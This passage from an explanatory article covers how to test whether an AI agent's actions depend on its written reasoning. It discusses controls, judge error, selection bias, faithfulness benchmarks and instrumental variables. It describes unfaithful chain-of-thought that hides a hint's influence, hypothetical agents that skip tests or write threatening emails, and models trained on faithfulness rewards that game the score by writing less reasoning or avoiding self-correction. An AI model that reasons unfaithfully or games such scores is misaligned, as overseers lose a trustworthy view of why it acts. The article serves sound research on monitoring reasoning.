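Suppose the placebo edit lowers the rate from 86% to 78%. Up to eight of the 54 points might then come merely from rewriting the sentence, although subtracting them assumes that a contradiction disturbs the agent no more than a paraphrase does. If the main edit also damages the form of the trace, as truncation did in *Why2Speak*, the placebo has to damage it in the same way. If the placebo shows no change, that result also needs enough runs to support it. With 100 continuations of each kind, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true difference of almost 10 points in either direction.

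Editing a sentence at a random position will usually have some effect, as it did in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles, because that sentence may matter. The experimenter is looking for a clearly larger effect from editing the chosen sentence than from editing others of similar length and position.

The positive control matters most when the main edit has no effect. It should use the same editing process as the main edit, so changing the user's request would not be enough. If the experimenter writes "I will run the tests first" into the agent's reasoning and the agent still skips the tests, the edited text may never have reached the model, or the test server may be down.

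Nothing the agent writes after the commit can affect the commit. If editing that later text changes the recorded outcome, the measurement must be faulty. For example, a language model that labels each run as careful or careless may be reading the whole log, and may label the same commit differently when the edited text includes a claim that there was plenty of time.

### When judges disagree

Software can record whether an agent ran the tests, but someone has to judge whether an email amounts to a threat, and the choice of judge can affect the result a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answer to match a misleading hint, and compared three ways of checking whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a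 panel of three language models to the search raised this to 82.6%, while a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The two methods differed most on sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The search and panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 of their 885 disagreements, only the search and panel counted the trace as acknowledging the hint. Young attributes this to Sonnet's stricter standard, which was whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

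Neither standard measures dependence on the reasoning, because nobody edited the traces. In a test that does compare edited and unedited traces, a judge's mistakes do different damage depending on whether they are the same in both sets of runs. If the judge catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

measured difference = true difference × (s − f).

With s = 90% and f = 10%, a true effect of 54 points would appear as 43. Error rates that are equal in both sets of runs only shrink an effect, but unequal rates can create one where none exists. Suppose an agent writes a threatening email in 40% of runs, with or without a hostile sentence in its reasoning. The judge catches 90% of the threats in both sets, but wrongly flags 30% of the harmless emails when it can see the hostile sentence and 10% when the sentence is gone. It will report threats in 54% of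 runs with the sentence and 42% without it, so the experimenter will find a 12-point effect that doesn't exist. Showing the judge only the email prevents this. Having a second judge label a sample from both sets helps to show whether the labels depend on the judge.

### Testing only the runs with correct answers

Researchers sometimes test only runs in which the model originally gave the right answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did. This makes it easier to say what the answer should become after an edit, but the score then describes only those runs.

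Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and gets 800 right. An experimenter edits its reasoning on every task, and the answer responds as it should on 640 of the 800 correct runs and 100 of the 200 incorrect ones. The score is 640/800 = 80% on the correct runs and 740/1,000 = 74% overall.

To derive the gap, let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the agent responded properly to the edit. Write E for the average over all tasks. The product AC is 1 only when both are 1, so the score on correct runs is E[AC] / E[C]. Subtracting the overall score gives

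gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

In the example, the covariance is 0.64 − 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.06, or six percentage points. The formula holds regardless of how the agent works. The gap is zero if the agent gets every task right, or if it responds to edits equally often on tasks it got right and tasks it got wrong.

Pan and Pan (2026) derived this formula in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* and measured the gap on arithmetic problems in which later steps use earlier results. They replaced one intermediate value in each problem and used a program to compute the new answer. GLM-5.3 solved 515 of the 1,000 original problems. It gave the correct new answer on 58.1% of those 515 and on 50.7% of all 1,000, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gaps for three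 other models were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant, though barely.

These numbers provide little evidence about tests that edit a model's reasoning, because Pan and Pan changed the text of the problem and the model worked through the new version from the beginning. To respond properly, the model had to solve a second, similar problem, which a model is more likely to do if it solved the first. Pan and Pan also designed a placebo version of each problem, but they used it to validate the problems and don't report how often each model passed it.

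Pan and Pan also compared how 18 papers chose their cases, and found that practice varied. Lanham and colleagues kept all their traces. Bogdan and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers for competition maths but used only right ones when analysing general-knowledge questions. Other researchers kept only cases where a hint had changed the answer, or where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The formula also covers these filters if C stands for whatever decides whether a case is kept. Because Pan and Pan picked the papers themselves, their review can't show how common each practice is.

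### Difficulty and shortcuts

A gap can arise because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of easy tasks and responds properly to an edit on 90% of them, and that both figures are 50% for hard tasks. Suppose also that, among tasks of equal difficulty, being right is unrelated to responding properly. If half the tasks are easy, the agent responds properly on 70% of all tasks but on 76% of those it got right, because most of those are easy. Difficulty is a confounder, and comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the gap.

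A shortcut, such as a remembered answer, causes a different problem. Suppose an agent relies on its written reasoning in half of 400 tasks and, independently, has a shortcut in half of them. It answers correctly if it relies on its reasoning or has a shortcut, but responds to edits to that reasoning only if it relies on it.

| | Has a shortcut | Has no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on its reasoning | 100 correct | 100 correct |
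| Doesn't rely on it | 100 correct | 100 wrong |

The agent relies on its reasoning in 50% of all tasks, but in 67% of the tasks it got right (200 of 300). Among those correct answers, it relies on its reasoning every time it lacks a shortcut and only half the time when it has one. An analyst who saw only the correct answers would think that shortcuts displace reasoning. A correct answer is a common effect of reasoning and shortcuts, which causal inference calls a collider, and selecting cases by a collider creates an association between its causes. Testing every run, including those with wrong answers, removes this bias, but matching tasks by difficulty doesn't.

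Pan and Pan couldn't establish which issue produced their gap. When they grouped GLM-5.3's problems by the number of values they could have edited, a rough measure of difficulty, differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, with an interval from about 27% to 69%, and the rest is unexplained. They had also planted suggested answers in the problems and found no sign that models used them under ordinary prompts. But 72% of the suggestions were correct, and their detector would miss a model that silently used a correct one.

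In principle, selecting only correct answers can reverse a comparison between models. In one of Pan and Pan's constructed examples, a model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50.4% on its correct answers, and one that relies on it 70% of the time scores 30.8%. The example requires reasoning without a shortcut to succeed only once in a thousand attempts. When Pan and Pan raised that success rate to one in ten, only three of the 39,999 combinations of settings they tried reversed the comparison.

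If the experimenter selects runs by their original answer and then assigns the edits at random, the comparison within those runs remains valid. Filtering rollouts by what the agent wrote after the edit, however, biases the comparison. If the experimenter keeps only runs with correct original answers, the score also leaves out the runs that went wrong, which usually worry a supervisor most.

### Scoring the tests against a known truth

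Researchers use controls to check a single experiment. To check a whole method, they apply it to cases where they believe they know which explanations are faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases for checking tests of faithfulness by changing the facts that a model works from. In one version of the model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first version but not for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

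A 2025 preprint compared seven tests on four kinds of task, using one model of 7 billion parameters and one of 9 billion. No test picked the right explanation more often than chance (50%) on every task with both models. The test that replaces the reasoning with filler was right for 82% of factual questions with the Qwen model but only 28% with the Gemma model. Paraphrasing was the steadiest method, reliably above 50% in five of the eight combinations of task and model, though never higher than 61%. The version published later that year ranks filler best overall, so the order of the tests isn't settled.

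The 50% baseline is unfair to tests that give only a yes or no. Zaman and Srivastava counted a pair as right only if the faithful explanation scored strictly higher, so a test that gave both explanations the same result was marked wrong on that pair. On factual questions with the Qwen model, the filler test scored 0.8% when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 82.4% when it recorded the change in the answer's probability. The yes-or-no version must have produced mostly ties. The gap is a good reason to record probabilities, but it doesn't show that the yes-or-no version ranks explanations wrongly.

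The supposed truth was also doubtful for one task, analogies. If changing the model's facts had worked, the faithful explanation should usually have been more predictable to the altered model than the other explanation. It was more predictable in fewer than half of the pairs.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva used models' behaviour to establish ground truth. Their Bona Fide benchmark, according to Pan and Pan, uses responses that were correct outright or that followed a wrong hint. Presumably a model that repeats a hint's wrong answer got it from the hint, so a trace that claims another source is unfaithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi report that tests that alter the trace did worse than chance against this kind of ground truth.

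Angdembay and colleagues used FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They report AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The table covers the 633 traces on which they could compare all the methods.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
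|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini reads the trace | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Remove steps and measure the effect | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The step-removal test did worse than guessing because it tended to rate the unfaithful traces as more faithful than the faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model whose answer rests on a rationalisation is more likely to lose it. The correctness of the answers also confounds the comparison. About 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, so flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful would beat most of the purpose-built tests without examining the reasoning.

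Removing steps may still measure dependence despite the low score. Levy and colleagues found that human readers are poor at judging which sentences mattered, and GPT-4o-mini may do well here mainly because it reads the same text as the human labelers. Angdembay and colleagues similarly say that the step-removal score tracks how closely the answer is tied to the reasoning more than it tracks the human labels. They also found the reversal on traces in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer, but the mediation tests showed that a trace can carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

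These benchmarks measure whether a test's results match planted facts, the source of a hinted answer, or human readers' judgments. An experimenter can instead build a known dependence into the agent and check whether the test detects it. If software deletes the trace just before the agent acts, the action can't depend on the trace, and a sound test should find no effect. If software deletes the prompt and leaves only the trace, the prompt can affect the action only through the trace. Mixing the two designs at random would show whether the test also gets intermediate cases right. Somov and colleagues came close to this when they had a program compute the decision from the model's checklist.

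### Perturbations as instruments

An experimenter may be able to influence a reasoning step but not set it, for instance if a provider displays an agent's reasoning but doesn't let anyone edit it. Economists handle such cases with an instrument, a variable that changes the suspected cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden common cause with the outcome.

Suppose the experimenter adds "the release is in ten minutes" to a random half of the prompts. The agent writes "time is short" in 70% of those runs and 20% of the others, and skips the tests in 55% and 40%. Dividing one change by the other gives

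(55% − 40%) / (70% − 20%) = 0.30,

an estimated effect of 30 percentage points, for the runs in which the added line made the agent write the sentence. The estimate is right only if the deadline affects the action solely through "time is short", and the agent can still read the prompt when it acts. If the deadline directly accounts for five of the 15 points, the sentence's effect is 10/50, or 20 points.

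As Pan and Pan describe it, *FACT-E* (2026) uses controlled perturbations of a trace as instruments for judging how its steps depend on one another. The same condition applies. A perturbed step can affect everything the model writes later, so the researcher has to rule out routes that avoid the step being tested. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the traces that *FACT-E* selected reached the right answer 54.09% of the time, compared with 41.00% and 42.62% for two self-correction methods. This makes the method useful for choosing among answers but doesn't validate it as a test of dependence, since a score that only tracked correctness would also select well.

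### Rewarding a model for its score

A developer who wants an agent to rely on its reasoning might reward it for doing well on one of these tests. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *CRoS* how this can go wrong. They trained Gemma-3-4B on logic and number puzzles, rewarding it either for correct answers alone or for correct answers plus a dependence score.

Two of the scores rose when truncating the reasoning changed the answer or lowered its probability. A model can raise such a score by writing so little useful reasoning that it has to guess the answer. When these scores were used as training rewards, the average trace shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350 with one and 316 with the other, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41% and 31%, respectively. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles fell from 41.8% to 34.2% with both.

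Another reward rose when an inserted mistake changed the answer, which gives a model an incentive not to correct mistakes. With this reward, the share of traces containing self-correction words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. In a game about combining numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was slightly higher, at 43.0%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. Training on Khanzadeh's audit would create the same incentive. So would Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, a training method that swaps operators such as plus and minus in a trace and penalises the model for keeping its answer.

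Yu and colleagues propose shuffling the lines of the trace instead, so that every line keeps its content. Their score is

F = ℓ(original trace) − average of ℓ(shuffled traces),

where ℓ is the average log probability per token of the model's original answer. The model they trained with this reward reached 46.8% on unfamiliar puzzles. When a hint had changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

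But the score measures something narrower than dependence. The coding agent might skip the tests because "time is short" and "the change is small", and it would probably skip them whichever sentence came first. Its action could depend on both sentences and still score close to zero. Yu and colleagues also compute ℓ with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so a rising score shows that the traces have changed but doesn't show that the trained model relies on them more.

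They argue that shuffling is less sensitive to content because the shuffling score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12 wherever they inserted a sentence that gave away the answer. The error-insertion score ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. That range is wider in absolute terms, but the shuffling score varied more in proportion to its size.

The gain in acknowledged hints is also hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model trained on shuffling was more sycophantic, scoring 0.218 compared with 0.139, so the two models' acknowledgement rates may describe different kinds of question. The shuffling-trained model also declined less often on one benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer (64.9%, compared with 68.7%). Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger reliance on reasoning may be responsible, because the model writes an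 answer it should have withheld and then repeats it.

Counterfactual Simulation Training, which Peter Hase and Christopher Potts published in 2026, changes the question rather than the trace. It rewards a model when a second model, the simulator, can use the trace to predict the first model's answers. The reward therefore favours traces that accurately describe the model's behaviour, but a trace can accurately describe behaviour without having caused it. After any such training, a developer needs a test other than the one used in the reward to find out whether dependence has increased.

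### Judging a published claim

A reader can ask these questions of any claim that an action did or didn't depend on a reasoning step:

- What replaced the step, and did the researchers keep, cut off or regenerate the text after it?
- How much did a paraphrase change the action, and how much did an edit elsewhere in the trace?
- If the researchers found no dependence, did a positive control show that they could have detected it?
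- How many runs did they leave out, and did they choose them by the answer, the action or anything the agent wrote after the edit?
- Who labelled the outcomes, and could the labeller see the edit?
- How wide is the margin of error, and how many steps did they test before reporting this one?
- Had anyone trained the model to score well on this test or a similar one?
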